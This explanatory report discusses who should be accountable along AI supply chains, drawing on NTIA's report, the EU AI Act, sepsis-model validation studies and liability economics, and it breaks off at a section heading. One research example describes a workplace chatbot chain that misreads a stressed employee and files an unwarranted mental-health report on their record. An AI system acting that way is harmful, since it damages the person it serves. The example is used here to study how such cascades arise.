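# Who Should Be Accountable Along the AI Value Chain When Deployment Is Unknown

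## The AI value chain and the question of who answers for it

An AI value chain, or AI supply chain, consists of the organisations and components that contribute to an AI product, from data and computing power to final use. Few companies build such a product from start to finish. One trains a model, others adapt and resell it, and another uses it on customers, patients or job applicants. When the product harms someone, several companies have usually contributed, and each has seen only part of what the others did. Somebody therefore has to decide who tests, documents and monitors the product, and who pays when it goes wrong. The decision is hardest for models that can serve many tasks, because their makers cannot know in advance how other companies will use them.

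### A product that screens résumés

A hypothetical but ordinary product that ranks job applications starts with a *model developer*, the organisation that trains a model others build on. Here the model is a *general-purpose model*, which can translate, summarise and write code. The developer did not design it to read résumés, and sells access to it over the internet.

A *vendor*, a company that sells an AI product, buys that access. Its engineers write standing instructions for scoring a résumé against a job description. They may also *fine-tune* the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as old applications and the recruiters' decisions on them. They add a screen that shows recruiters a ranked list, and the company markets the product under its own name. In its documents and sales material, the vendor states the product's *intended purpose*, for instance ranking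 English-language applications for office jobs.

An *integrator* then connects the product to a customer's data, software and procedures. It links the ranking to the employer's personnel records, picks the fields that reach the model, and sets up what happens after a score, such as an automatic rejection letter. The employer is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. Its managers choose which vacancies to run through the product, where to set the cut-off, and whether anyone reads the applications that fall below it. The applicants come last. They supply the data and are affected by the result, but they have no contract with the vendor or the developer and may not know that either exists. The developer's end of this chain is called *upstream* and the employer's end *downstream*.

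Suppose the product gives a low score to a qualified applicant who took two years off to care for a parent. The model may have learned from its training text to associate career gaps with weaker candidates. The vendor's instructions may reward unbroken experience. The integrator may have misread a date field, or the employer may have set the cut-off so high that tiny differences in score decide who gets an interview. All of these can be true at once, and each company can say, with some justification, that its own part worked as described.

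### Accountability, responsibility and liability

The differences between responsibility, accountability and liability matter here, though people often use the words interchangeably. *Responsibility* concerns whose job something is, or whose conduct contributed to an outcome. *Accountability* adds a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Liability*, a legal obligation to compensate for harm, is one form of accountability.

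If the vendor's engineers have the job of checking the ranking for bias against older applicants, the vendor is responsible for that check. It is accountable if a regulator or a customer can demand the results and then fine it or cancel the contract. It is liable if a court can make it pay a rejected applicant. Responsibility, accountability and liability can fall to different companies. A court might order the employer to pay for a fault that the vendor's engineers introduced, and the employer's contract might give it no way to recover the money.

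Goodman (2024) sets out a similar idea in *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report*, written for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications and information policy. The report describes accountability as a series of inputs that lead to consequences. Documentation, disclosures and access to the system give evaluators information to examine it, for example through audits or *red teaming* (deliberate attempts to make a system fail under test). Their findings then feed into liability, regulation and buyers' choices. By this standard, a vendor that publishes a long test report is not yet accountable if nobody can act on its contents.

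### A network more than a line

The row of companies in the example is a simplification, because one company often holds several roles. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* that OpenAI is a research lab, a model provider and the deployer of its own chatbot. The employer could likewise drop the vendor and have its own staff build a screening tool on the developer's model.

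Companies can also supply each other. Cen and colleagues call an organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and receives models from it, so each is upstream of the other. They also record that ByteDance, the Chinese internet company, gained access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud service. In that case, Microsoft was an intermediary between OpenAI, which trained the models, and ByteDance, which used them.

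To map these relationships, Cen and colleagues started from 36 large model providers. They searched Google for each provider's partnerships, investments and other deals in every month from November 2022 to October 2026, then used a language model to extract the relationships from the results. They published the dataset in November 2026. It draws on more than 13,000 documents and covers about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after stricter filtering that removes names that appear fewer than three times. The extraction seems fairly reliable: of 50 relationships the researchers checked by hand, 45 were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and four could not be verified.

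The best-connected tenth of firms account for about 80 per cent of established relationships between companies and about 85 per cent of relationships that concern models. This concentration would suggest that a duty on a few dozen developers could reach a very large number of products, but some of it must come from the method, because a search that starts from 36 names will tend to find those names at the centre. The measure also counts all reported relationships equally, whatever their size. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting firms by revenue would show even more concentration.

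They acknowledge the dataset's bias towards large model developers, which matters a good deal for accountability. Their sources are public and mostly in English. Famous companies announce their partnerships, but a regional employer that buys screening software from a small vendor rarely does, and the contract stays private. The dataset is therefore a poor guide to the downstream part of the chain, where most of the organisations probably are. The true number of participants is almost certainly much higher than 9,700.

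Companies inside the chain also have trouble seeing much beyond their contractual partners. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh, whose work Cen and colleagues draw on, call this limit the "accountability horizon". The employer knows its vendor but may not know which model the vendor uses, or that the vendor switched models last month.

### NTIA's question and its answer

The US government put the problem to the public in April 2023, in NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023), a list of 34 questions. Question 15 began from some awkward facts. Products often end up in applications quite unlike those their developers had in mind, training data may come from the customer, and faults can arise at either end of the chain. NTIA then asked:

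- (a) where in the value chain accountability efforts should focus;
- (b) how to coordinate and communicate efforts at different points in the chain;
- (c) how vendors should work with customers on audits and assessments, what role these should have in purchasing, and whether practices such as liability waivers would help to make audits credible;
- (d) how accountability measures can accommodate unknowns about the final use, given that a system's effects depend on its context.

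Part (d) makes the other parts harder, since a plan for dividing up the work normally assumes that someone knows what the product is for. NTIA noted that a developer that trains a tool on a customer's data may be unable to tell how the customer collected it, and that the customer may later use the tool in ways the developer neither foresaw nor intended. An auditor in this situation has to decide whose data, which models and whose decisions to examine before the audit can begin.

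NTIA received more than 1,400 comments, about 175 of them from organisations. It responded in March 2024 in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain*, a chapter of Goodman's report. The case for holding developers accountable was that they make critical early decisions, know things about the model that others do not, and may be best placed to manage certain risks. The case for holding deployers accountable was that context shapes a system's actual effects and some risks emerge only in use. Downstream companies may also fine-tune a model, making it safer or more dangerous.

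Some commenters focused on one part of the value chain. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to concentrate on the organisations that operate AI systems, because their decisions affect society most. ARC, a research group that studies dangerous capabilities in models, argued that testing a system only under the terms of its intended deployment is insufficient, and that evaluators should also try fine-tuning and other widely available tools on it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since ARC was concerned with what anyone could do with a model and the Center for Data Innovation with what a particular operator does with it.

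NTIA concluded that developers and deployers should both be accountable, according to their roles, and noted that the chain also includes vendors, buyers, evaluators and others who may be neither. It wanted developers to tell deployers about intended uses, and deployers to report back on the changes they make and the effects they observe.

This answer to part (a) rules out little beyond the extreme positions. It does not settle whether the vendor or the employer should test the screening product on people with career gaps. NTIA acknowledged this, writing that the allocations of responsibility "will require attention and elaboration elsewhere". It answered part (b) better, with the two-way exchange of information. For part (d), it mainly offered ways to learn about uses as they happen, such as incident reports and audits.

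Some of that later work was supposed to come from the report's eight recommendations. One, on liability, was for federal agencies to work with stakeholders to determine how existing rules apply to AI and where they need additions. Goodman expected this to help determine who is accountable for harms throughout the value chain. Other recommendations were to require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, possibly create national registries of high-risk deployments and incidents, and make sound AI governance a condition of federal contracts and grants.

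None of this was binding, and the report also relied on work under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. NTIA's recommendations do not appear to have led to any federal rule dividing duties along the chain. The closest later development concerns outside evaluation. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. These commitments are voluntary and cover companies near the top of the chain, not the vendor, integrator or employer in the example.

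### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duties by law, though its terms, listed on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, fit the example only roughly. A *provider* is whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The model developer is therefore the provider of a model, and the vendor is the provider of a system. The employer is a *deployer*, and would also be a provider if it built its own tool. The Act has no separate term for the integrator. It may count as a *distributor* if it resells the product, or as a provider if it puts its own name on it. If it only connects the software, it may be neither.

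The Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities and AI systems according to the risks they pose, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing explains. It bans some practices and imposes its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems, with more duties for providers than for deployers. Recruitment is a high-risk use, and the European Commission's *Employment* page gives an automated job matching and ranking tool as an example. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Those for high-risk systems such as the screening product were due a year later, but lawmakers postponed them in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) because the technical standards for showing compliance were late. Most high-risk duties, including those for recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI embedded in regulated products,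 such as medical devices and toys, apply from 2 August 2028.

Even then, the rules will not apply to every screening product at once. Under the European Union's amended text, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The law firm Cooley reads this exemption as also covering later units of the same type and model if the design stays materially the same. Vendors of screening software may replace the underlying model every few months, and regulators will have to decide whether such a replacement counts as a significant design change.

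## Why a model's effects depend on where it is deployed

If the vendor of the screening product replaces its underlying model, applicants' scores may change suddenly even though the employer has changed nothing. The same model may also work well for one employer and badly for another, because its effects depend on who applies, where managers set the cut-off and whether anyone reads the results. No single company controls or can see all of these factors.

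### What each company controls and can see

The model developer chooses the training data, the design of the model and the terms on which others may use it. It has its own test results and, if it runs the model on its own computers, the text that customers send. From that text it might guess that a customer is ranking job applicants, but it cannot see the cut-off score, the rejection letters or the people who receive them. The developer of an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change, does not receive the text when others run the model on their own computers.

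The vendor, which chose the model and wrote the scoring instructions, can test its product and listen to complaints, but it usually knows little about the model's training data and may never learn how each customer sets the cut-off. The integrator controls the connections and knows the employer's databases in detail, but it often leaves once the software is running, before there are any results.

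The employer controls how the product is used, sees those results most clearly, and can compare the model's ranking with its recruiters' opinions. It normally cannot inspect the model or the training data. It also never finds out how rejected applicants would have done in the job, so wrongful rejections are hard for anyone in the chain to detect. Applicants know the reason for a career gap but cannot tell whether the gap affected their score.

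### The accountability horizon

In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) suggest that a company can see only one or perhaps two steps along the chain, a limit called the accountability horizon. Beyond that, the company may not know who is involved or where the data go. The paper is conceptual, so the distance is an informed judgement rather than a measurement.

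The horizon makes risk assessment especially difficult, because an assessor needs to know how the model was built, which the deployer doesn't know, and how it is used, which the developer doesn't know. Models also change, and a customer that assessed one version may have neither the information nor the staff to assess the next. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for these chains, even though much AI law relies on it. That seems too strong. Their argument shows that one company's assessment will be incomplete, but an incomplete assessment can still find faults, and two companies can combine what they know. Their own proposals for extending the horizon include requiring AI suppliers to check who their customers are and what they intend to do, though this would extend it by only a step or two along the chain.

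*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why a deployer may be unaware of a risk that arose upstream: the supplier keeps it confidential, the supplier does not know about it either, or it comes from the way several companies' components interact and appears only in use. A duty to disclose would help only with the first, because suppliers cannot disclose risks they have not noticed.

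Engineers may also stop considering a system's effects well before they reach the limit of what they can foresee. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The engineers acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but they often thought that dealing with it was someone else's job in the chain. One compared his work to making pipe-making equipment that a buyer then used to make gun barrels. Another, who had assembled a translation demo from open-source parts, did not take full responsibility for the framework because he had not built it. He left any bias in the translations to the client who would deploy the service. A technical lead whose company sold virtual-reality software to defence clients could "turn a blind eye to certain social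 aspects" because programme managers dealt with the customers.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes to modularity, the practice of building software from parts that engineers can use without understanding how they work inside. Modularity makes large systems manageable, but Widder (2023) explains in *AI supply chains make it easy to disavow ethical accountability* that it also breaks up the knowledge people would need to feel responsible. The interviews are good evidence of how this reasoning works, but they don't reliably show how common it is, because Widder and Nafus recruited partly through existing contacts and referrals, and 26 of the 27 participants were men. The first version of their paper also came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT, so engineers at today's large developers may think differently.

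### What a developer cannot know in advance

"Unknown use" covers several gaps in a developer's knowledge. Testing before release can narrow some of them considerably but hardly affects others.

| Unknown | What the developer can learn before release | What only use reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | How the model performs on tasks the developer thinks of | Tasks nobody thought of, and how common each task is |
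| Users and affected people | How results differ between groups in the test data | Who uses the system in practice, and whom it affects |
| Later modification | How easily fine-tuning or new instructions change the model's behaviour | Which changes other companies make |
| Connected software | How the model behaves with typical tools and databases | Faults in a particular customer's data and connections |
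| Human oversight | How many errors reviewers catch in a trial | Whether busy staff go on checking |
| Scale | How often errors occur per thousand uses | How many people an error reaches, and how many companies share it |

Human oversight is probably the hardest deployment factor to study in advance. A recruiter who knows that researchers are watching may read every low-scoring application, but stop in a week when 500 arrive. Scale is easy to overlook because it doesn't change any single decision. An applicant rejected by one employer whose model marks down career gaps can try elsewhere, but if most large employers use products built on that model, they may all reject the applicant for the same reason, and no employer would notice from its own records.

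For most rows of the table, testing before release can show how a model behaves under given conditions, but not which conditions will occur after deployment or how often.

### A worked example

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much this matters. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer to 0.1 per cent of ordinary questions and 5 per cent of questions about drug dosage. If *p* is the share of questions that concern dosage, the overall failure rate is:

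(1 − *p*) × 0.1% + *p* × 5%

Suppose a model fails on 5% of questions about dosage and 0.1% of other questions. Among the general public, perhaps 1% of questions are about dosage, so the overall failure rate is about 0.15% (0.099% + 0.05%). In a hospital where half the questions are about dosage, it is 2.55% (0.05% + 2.5%). The same model therefore fails about 17 times as often per question in the hospital.

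The developer could easily miss this. If it tests the model on 2,000 questions typical of the general public, only about 20 will concern dosage. If the model gets 5 per cent of dosage questions wrong, there is more than a one-in-three chance that it answers all 20 correctly. A developer that anticipates hospital use can write a thousand dosage questions and measure the 5 per cent failure rate fairly precisely, but it still needs the hospital to supply *p*.

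The hospital cannot work out how many patients will come to harm from the 2.55 per cent error rate alone. Out of 10,000 questions, the model would answer 255 wrongly, 250 of them about dosage. If a pharmacist checks every dose and catches nine errors in ten, 25 wrong doses get through, but all 250 do if the hospital drops the check because the model seems reliable. The example also favours the developer by assuming that the 5 per cent error rate stays fixed. Doctors may use abbreviations or ask about rarer drugs than the test questions did, and then the developer's figure would be wrong for that hospital too.

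### One sepsis model in different hospitals

Hospitals offer some of the best real-world evidence because they keep detailed records of what happened to each patient. In 2018, Epic, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan, tested the model on past records from 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays.

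The sepsis model had a measured area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, the model identified 33 per cent of sepsis cases, and only 12 per cent of its positive predictions were correct.

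Epic disputed the study, and part of the gap between their accuracy figures came from how each defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, a definition the researchers considered imprecise and of little clinical use. One of the researchers nonetheless accepts, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, that Epic's analysis was not wrong. A developer can therefore report an accurate figure that does not measure what the customer needs to know.

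Later tests elsewhere gave very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external studies of this first version found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. Some of that spread must come from differences in method. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, removed much of that difference by applying one method to 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. The AUC of version 1 still varied from 0.65 to 0.84.

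They mainly studied version 2 of the sepsis model, which Epic released in 2022. Hospitals can fine-tune this version on their own past patients, and all four health systems did. Version 2 beat version 1 at every site, with AUCs from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth, a hospital in Cleveland that serves many poorer patients. The sites still needed very different thresholds. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, Michigan had to flag everyone who reached 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could wait until 37. Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's threshold. At the thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, between 13 and 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis.

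The researchers suggest several causes. The model did better where more patients already had sepsis on arrival, and worse at specialist centres with more complicated cases. It also cannot give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so the study had to leave out about 30 per cent of sepsis cases at Michigan and 10 per cent at Emory. How quickly a hospital draws and analyses blood depends on its staff and laboratory, so Epic could not have discovered it by testing the model alone.

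Four sites are too few to separate these causes. The four copies of version 2 were also not strictly the same model after local fine-tuning, so the spread for version 1 is cleaner evidence. The comparison should still worry developers of general-purpose models, because performance varied widely even though Epic knew what its model was for, who would use it and what kind of records it would read. Version 2 performed better but has been slow to replace version 1. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, representing 731 hospitals, used version 2 and that more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

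### Faults that arise between companies

The sepsis studies concern one supplier and its customers. Longer chains add faults that come from the links between companies. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) examines two of these faults with proofs and experiments.

One is the loss of accuracy when companies pass explanations along. Hopkins and colleagues imagine a hiring tool that relies on other companies' services to process résumés and recommendation letters. The tool's developer has to explain each decision, but it can examine only its own model and must take its suppliers' word for theirs. An explanation here is a set of numbers that estimate how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The developer multiplies its own numbers by its suppliers', following the chain rule from calculus. Every explanation contains a small error, and multiplication carries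 the errors forward. For a straight chain of *d* models, Hopkins and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of the final explanation is at most:

*C*^(*d*−1) × *E* + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*^(*d*−2))

*E* is the error in the explanation from the far end of the chain, and *C* and *K* are constants that depend on the models and the noise in the estimates. When *C* is greater than 1, this limit grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

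In simulations using artificial data, longer and wider chains of small neural networks produced combined explanations that were further from those a company with access to every model would have given. A rejected applicant who followed one of these explanations would also have had to change more about their application to reverse the decision. The networks were far simpler than commercial products, so the size of the error in those products remains unknown, but the mechanism is general. A company could avoid the error by querying its suppliers' models hundreds or thousands of times for each explanation, at a much higher cost.

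The other experiment concerns choices that a downstream company cannot fully reverse. Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to tell land birds from water birds in photographs. The background, land or water, stood in for a sensitive trait such as sex, which should not affect the answer. They trained the upstream models to meet a fairness rule, with varying strictness, and then fine-tuned them under the downstream company's own fairness rule.

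Fine-tuning could undo the upstream rule, but the stricter that rule had been, the more accuracy the downstream models lost for a given level of fairness. The upstream rule influenced this trade-off more than the downstream one did. If the same holds for hiring, a vendor could miss its own fairness target because of an upstream decision it didn't know about. However, this evidence comes from bird photographs, which are very different from job applications, and Hopkins and colleagues stress that they are not arguing against upstream fairness rules. They expect many other design choices, including having no rule, to have similar effects.

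Components can also cause harm together when each does roughly what its maker intended. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, call the build-up of such effects a cascade. In their example, an employee who is momentarily stressed tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and another company's service classifies all this as a mental health crisis. The language model receives the classification along with a crisis plan and writes a suitable reply. The system then files a formal report, which puts a case on the employee's record.

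An evaluator who tested only the language model would find nothing wrong, because its reply suited the information it received. An evaluator who tested the whole chatbot might notice the unnecessary report but would struggle to trace it to a component. Neumann and Singh expect AI agents to make this harder, because an agent can choose its tools while it works and may assemble a different chain each time. Their paper includes no measurements, so it shows that such cascades are possible but not how often they happen.

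### Whether safety is a property of the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, come close to arguing that it is pointless to ask whether a model is safe, because so much depends on its surroundings. They are mainly concerned with misuse, and their best example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that lures someone to a harmful website. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline, with a link. The harm lies in the website, whose contents are not part of the model's input. A developer could therefore reliably prevent its model from writing phishing emails only by preventing it from writing emails at all. For this reason, Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, for instance in email scanners and lists of blocked websites.

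They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They first listed intimate images made without consent too, but changed their minds after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, because legitimate users would lose little compared with what they would lose if models refused to write any emails. This weakens the slogan somewhat, because it means that restricting a model can be worthwhile even when the model lacks the context to separate good uses from bad, provided the legitimate uses it blocks matter little.

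The main challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is that some capabilities would be dangerous almost anywhere. If a model could guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon, its developer could recognise the danger without knowing which hospitals or employers had bought access. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that information about pathogens is already online and that the difficult parts are obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result. That was a judgement about the models of early 2024, and it needs checking again with each new generation. They accept much of this, since they want testers to look for new offensive capabilities and warn of them early. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) takes what seems the more defensible view, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the place of use, and that blanket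 statements either way are unhelpful.

Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides are estimating different things. The failure rate in the dosage example is an average over one hospital's questions, so nobody can calculate it without knowing the hospital. The danger from a model that can help make weapons is closer to a maximum, because it depends mostly on the most dangerous person who can get access to the model. A developer can study that danger before release by finding out what a determined, well-equipped person could do with the model. Context still matters, because access controls and outside defences affect how much harm such a person could do. But a developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over access and should assume that the most dangerous user will have a copy.

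## How to decide which actor should carry a duty

The developer is the obvious company to check a model for dangerous capabilities before release, but most duties are harder to assign. When a product for screening job applicants marks down people with career gaps, four companies could each have done something about it. Lawmakers have several tests for choosing among them, and the tests often point to different companies.

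### Six tests applied to the screening product

Suppose the model has picked up an association between career gaps and weak candidates. The developer is a large company abroad and the vendor is a start-up with 12 staff. The integrator has finished its work and left, and the employer is a local firm that has set a high cut-off. The usual tests then give these answers:

| Test | Company it favours here | Reason |
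|---|---|---|
| Who controls the risk? | Employer | It can lower the cut-off tomorrow, or have a recruiter read the rejected applications |
| Who knows of the risk? | Vendor | It knows that the model is ranking résumés and can test how gaps affect scores |
| Who can prevent the harm most cheaply? | Vendor or employer | One change by the vendor helps every customer, but perhaps few customers need it |
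| Who profits? | Vendor and employer | The vendor makes sales and the employer saves recruiters' time, while the developer earns a small fee per résumé |
| Who can pay? | Developer | One large claim could bankrupt the vendor |
| Whom can a regulator reach? | Employer | It is in the same country as the applicants and already has to obey employment law |

The answer depends on the facts. If the integrator, which is not in the table, had misread a date field, control and cost would both favour giving it the duty.

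Control is the most intuitive test, but it is ambiguous in a chain because the developer, the vendor and the employer each control something that might have prevented the harm to the applicant. If the test is instead actual knowledge of a risk, a company can escape the duty by not looking, and Widder and Nafus's interviews with engineers show how easily people come to think that looking is someone else's job. It is better to base the duty on what a company could have found out at reasonable cost. For example, the vendor could have given the model pairs of résumés that were identical except for a two-year gap and compared the scores.

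The profit test rests on the idea that whoever gains from an activity should, in fairness, bear its losses too. It is a poor guide to preventing harm, since a company can earn a lot from a product it cannot change, and economists tend to leave it out. In *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, Shavell (2002) accepts that people care whether a wrongdoer compensates the victim, but for convenience he excludes such ideas of fairness from most of his analysis. Anyone who thinks fairness should decide who carries a duty will therefore find the economic arguments incomplete.

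Whether a company can pay and whether regulators can reach it both matter in practice. A company that would go bankrupt before it paid a large claim has less to lose from carelessness, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem, and a duty does very little if no regulator can find the company that holds it. But neither test identifies the company that can fix the product, and the second tends to put the duty on whoever is closest to the victim. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example from current law, in which the human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step faces liability but the designer of the memory or retrieval software that caused the error does not.

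It seems sensible to use control, knowledge and cost to decide which company has to prevent the harm, and ability to pay and reach to decide who else must answer for it if that company fails. In the example, the vendor would test for the effect of career gaps, and the employer would have to deal with the applicant's complaint even if the vendor had disappeared.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The cost test has the most theory behind it. Its central idea is the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party that can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. Manta's *Best Cost Avoider* attributes this idea to the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Shavell explains it with an accident that would cause a loss of 100, which one party can prevent for 10 and the other for 20. If both act, the extra 20 achieves nothing, so only the first party should act.

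Suppose the screening vendor can cancel the penalty for career gaps by rewriting its instructions, at a cost of 500. If each of its 40 customers would otherwise spend 100 correcting the scores, the vendor is the cheapest cost avoider. But if only three customers set the cut-off high enough for the penalty to matter, those three can solve the problem for a total of 300. The vendor cannot tell which case applies without knowing how its customers use the product.

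Courts make a related comparison in negligence cases. In a 1947 opinion, the US judge Learned Hand wrote that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose cost, *B*, is less than the probability of the loss, *P*, multiplied by its size, *L*. Calabresi and Hirschoff preferred a strict liability test, which spares the court this calculation. The court instead places the loss on the party that was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. This suits AI value chains fairly well, because a judge is unlikely to know what it costs to retrain a model. The loss can also fall on a different company than it would under the simple cost test, because the developer with the cheapest fix may have no way of finding out that anyone needs it.

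Some scholars doubt that anyone can identify the cheapest cost avoider. As *The Economics of Strict Liability* reports, Professor Rizzo argues that technological change, the ambiguity of what people can foresee and the lack of an objective measure of social cost make the concept too elusive for courts to apply. He prefers strict liability because it avoids the inquiry. His objection is serious for AI, where costs change every few months, but strict liability doesn't help much. It is simple when one party caused the accident, but in a chain of four companies a court still has to choose which one is strictly liable, unless it holds all of them liable and leaves them to argue about their shares.

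### When both companies should act

Shavell warns that the cheapest cost avoider can mislead, because in most real accidents both parties ought to do something. His two-party model covers those cases. One party spends *x* on precautions and the other spends *y*. The probability of an accident, *p*(*x*, *y*), falls as either of them spends more, and an accident causes harm *h*. The aim is to minimise the total of precautions and expected harm:

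*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*) × *h*

Under this formula, spending another dollar on precaution is worthwhile only if it reduces expected harm by more than a dollar.

In Shavell's numerical example, one party, say a driver, can take care at a cost of 3, the other, say a cyclist, can do so at a cost of 2, and an accident causes a loss of 100. The probability of an accident is 15 per cent if neither takes care, 12 per cent if only the cyclist does, 10 per cent if only the driver does and 6 per cent if both do. The cost of care plus the expected accident loss is therefore 15, 14, 13 and 11 respectively, so both should take care. Shavell adds that a court usually cannot work out the right level of care for one party without knowing what the other's precautions cost and achieve. Lawmakers who write a duty for developers one year and a duty for deployers the next will have the same difficulty.

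Shavell's model needs an adjustment before it fits an AI value chain. Its second party is the victim, who often bears the loss and therefore has a reason to be careful. In hiring, the developer and the employer both contribute to the harm, while the rejected applicant can do almost nothing to prevent it. If the law makes only the employer pay, the developer has no direct reason to spend anything on prevention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also concludes from Shavell's work that when several parties can each reduce a harm, exempting one from liability encourages it to invest too little in prevention.

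Making deployers pay for only part of the harm they cause has a similar effect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models this case and concludes that these deployers will check their systems too little, and that their checking approaches zero as the fraction they pay does. This is partly because one deployer's checks produce precedents, tools and knowledge that other deployers can use for free.

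The type of liability also affects which precautions a company takes and how much it uses a risky product. A court can find out whether the employer had a written policy on human review, but it can hardly find out how carefully its recruiters did the reviews. Shavell shows that a company liable only for negligence has a reason to take the precautions that a court will examine, whereas a strictly liable company has a reason to take all the worthwhile ones. Negligence liability also encourages companies to do too much of a risky activity. An employer that has met the standard of care does not pay for the remaining harm, so it has no reason to consider that harm when deciding how many vacancies to run through the product.

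### A worked example with 1,000 deployments

As a hypothetical example of how the two-party model applies, suppose companies use a general-purpose AI model in 1,000 deployments. The expected harm is 1,000 for each of 100 deployments, in uses such as hiring or medical advice, and 10 for each of the other 900, in uses such as drafting advertisements. Total expected harm is 109,000.

A deployer can spend 100 on a fix that removes 70 per cent of the harm from its own deployment. This prevents harm worth 700 in a risky deployment but only 7 in a safe one, so only the 100 risky deployers should make the fix. The developer can spend 20,000 on a fix that removes 40 per cent of the remaining harm across all deployments.

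If the 100 risky deployers act, the remaining harm is 100 × 300 + 900 × 10 = 39,000. The developer's fix would prevent 40 per cent of that, or 15,600, which is less than the fix costs. But if 300 deployments are risky and 700 are safe, the harm remaining after the risky deployers act is 97,000. The fix would then prevent 38,800 of it and be well worth making.

This table gives the total cost of precautions plus remaining harm:

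| Who acts | 100 risky deployments | 300 risky deployments |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 109,000 | 307,000 |
| Developer only | 85,400 | 204,200 |
| Risky deployers only | 49,000 | 127,000 |
| Developer and risky deployers | 53,400 | 108,200 |
| All 1,000 deployers, but not the developer | 132,700 | 192,100 |

With 100 risky deployments, a uniform duty on all deployers is worse than no duty, because 900 companies each spend 100 to prevent 7 of harm. This is a good argument for making downstream duties depend on how the AI is used.

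The developer's best choice also depends on whether deployers make their own fixes. If none of them does, the upstream fix prevents 43,600 of harm and is worth making even with 100 risky deployments. It is already worth making once 16 of those 100 deployers fail to make their own.

The developer can compare the costs of being wrong even if it doesn't know how many deployments are risky or how many deployers will act. Suppose it trusts the risky deployers to act but cannot tell whether there are 100 or 300 of them. If it makes the fix and there are only 100, it wastes 4,400. If it does nothing and there are 300, society loses 18,800. Making the fix is the better choice if the chance of there being 300 is more than about 19 per cent. Reports from deployers about their uses would remove much of this uncertainty, and a duty to provide them makes sense if the reports cost less than the mistakes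 they prevent.

Even a fully informed developer might not act, because it would pay the 20,000 for the fix while others received the benefit. It could try to recover this by charging each deployer 20 more. With 300 risky deployments, a risky deployer that had to pay for its own harm would gain 120 from the fix and should accept the higher price, but a safe one would gain only 4, which is less than the increase. Charging risky deployers more would work better, but the developer would have to know which ones they are.

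The example assumes that each fix works equally well whether or not the other is in place. That may be wrong if, for instance, a deployer has tuned its fix to the old version of the model. The example also measures both a lost job and a bad advertisement in money, which many people would reject.

### How a weak standard can lower safety

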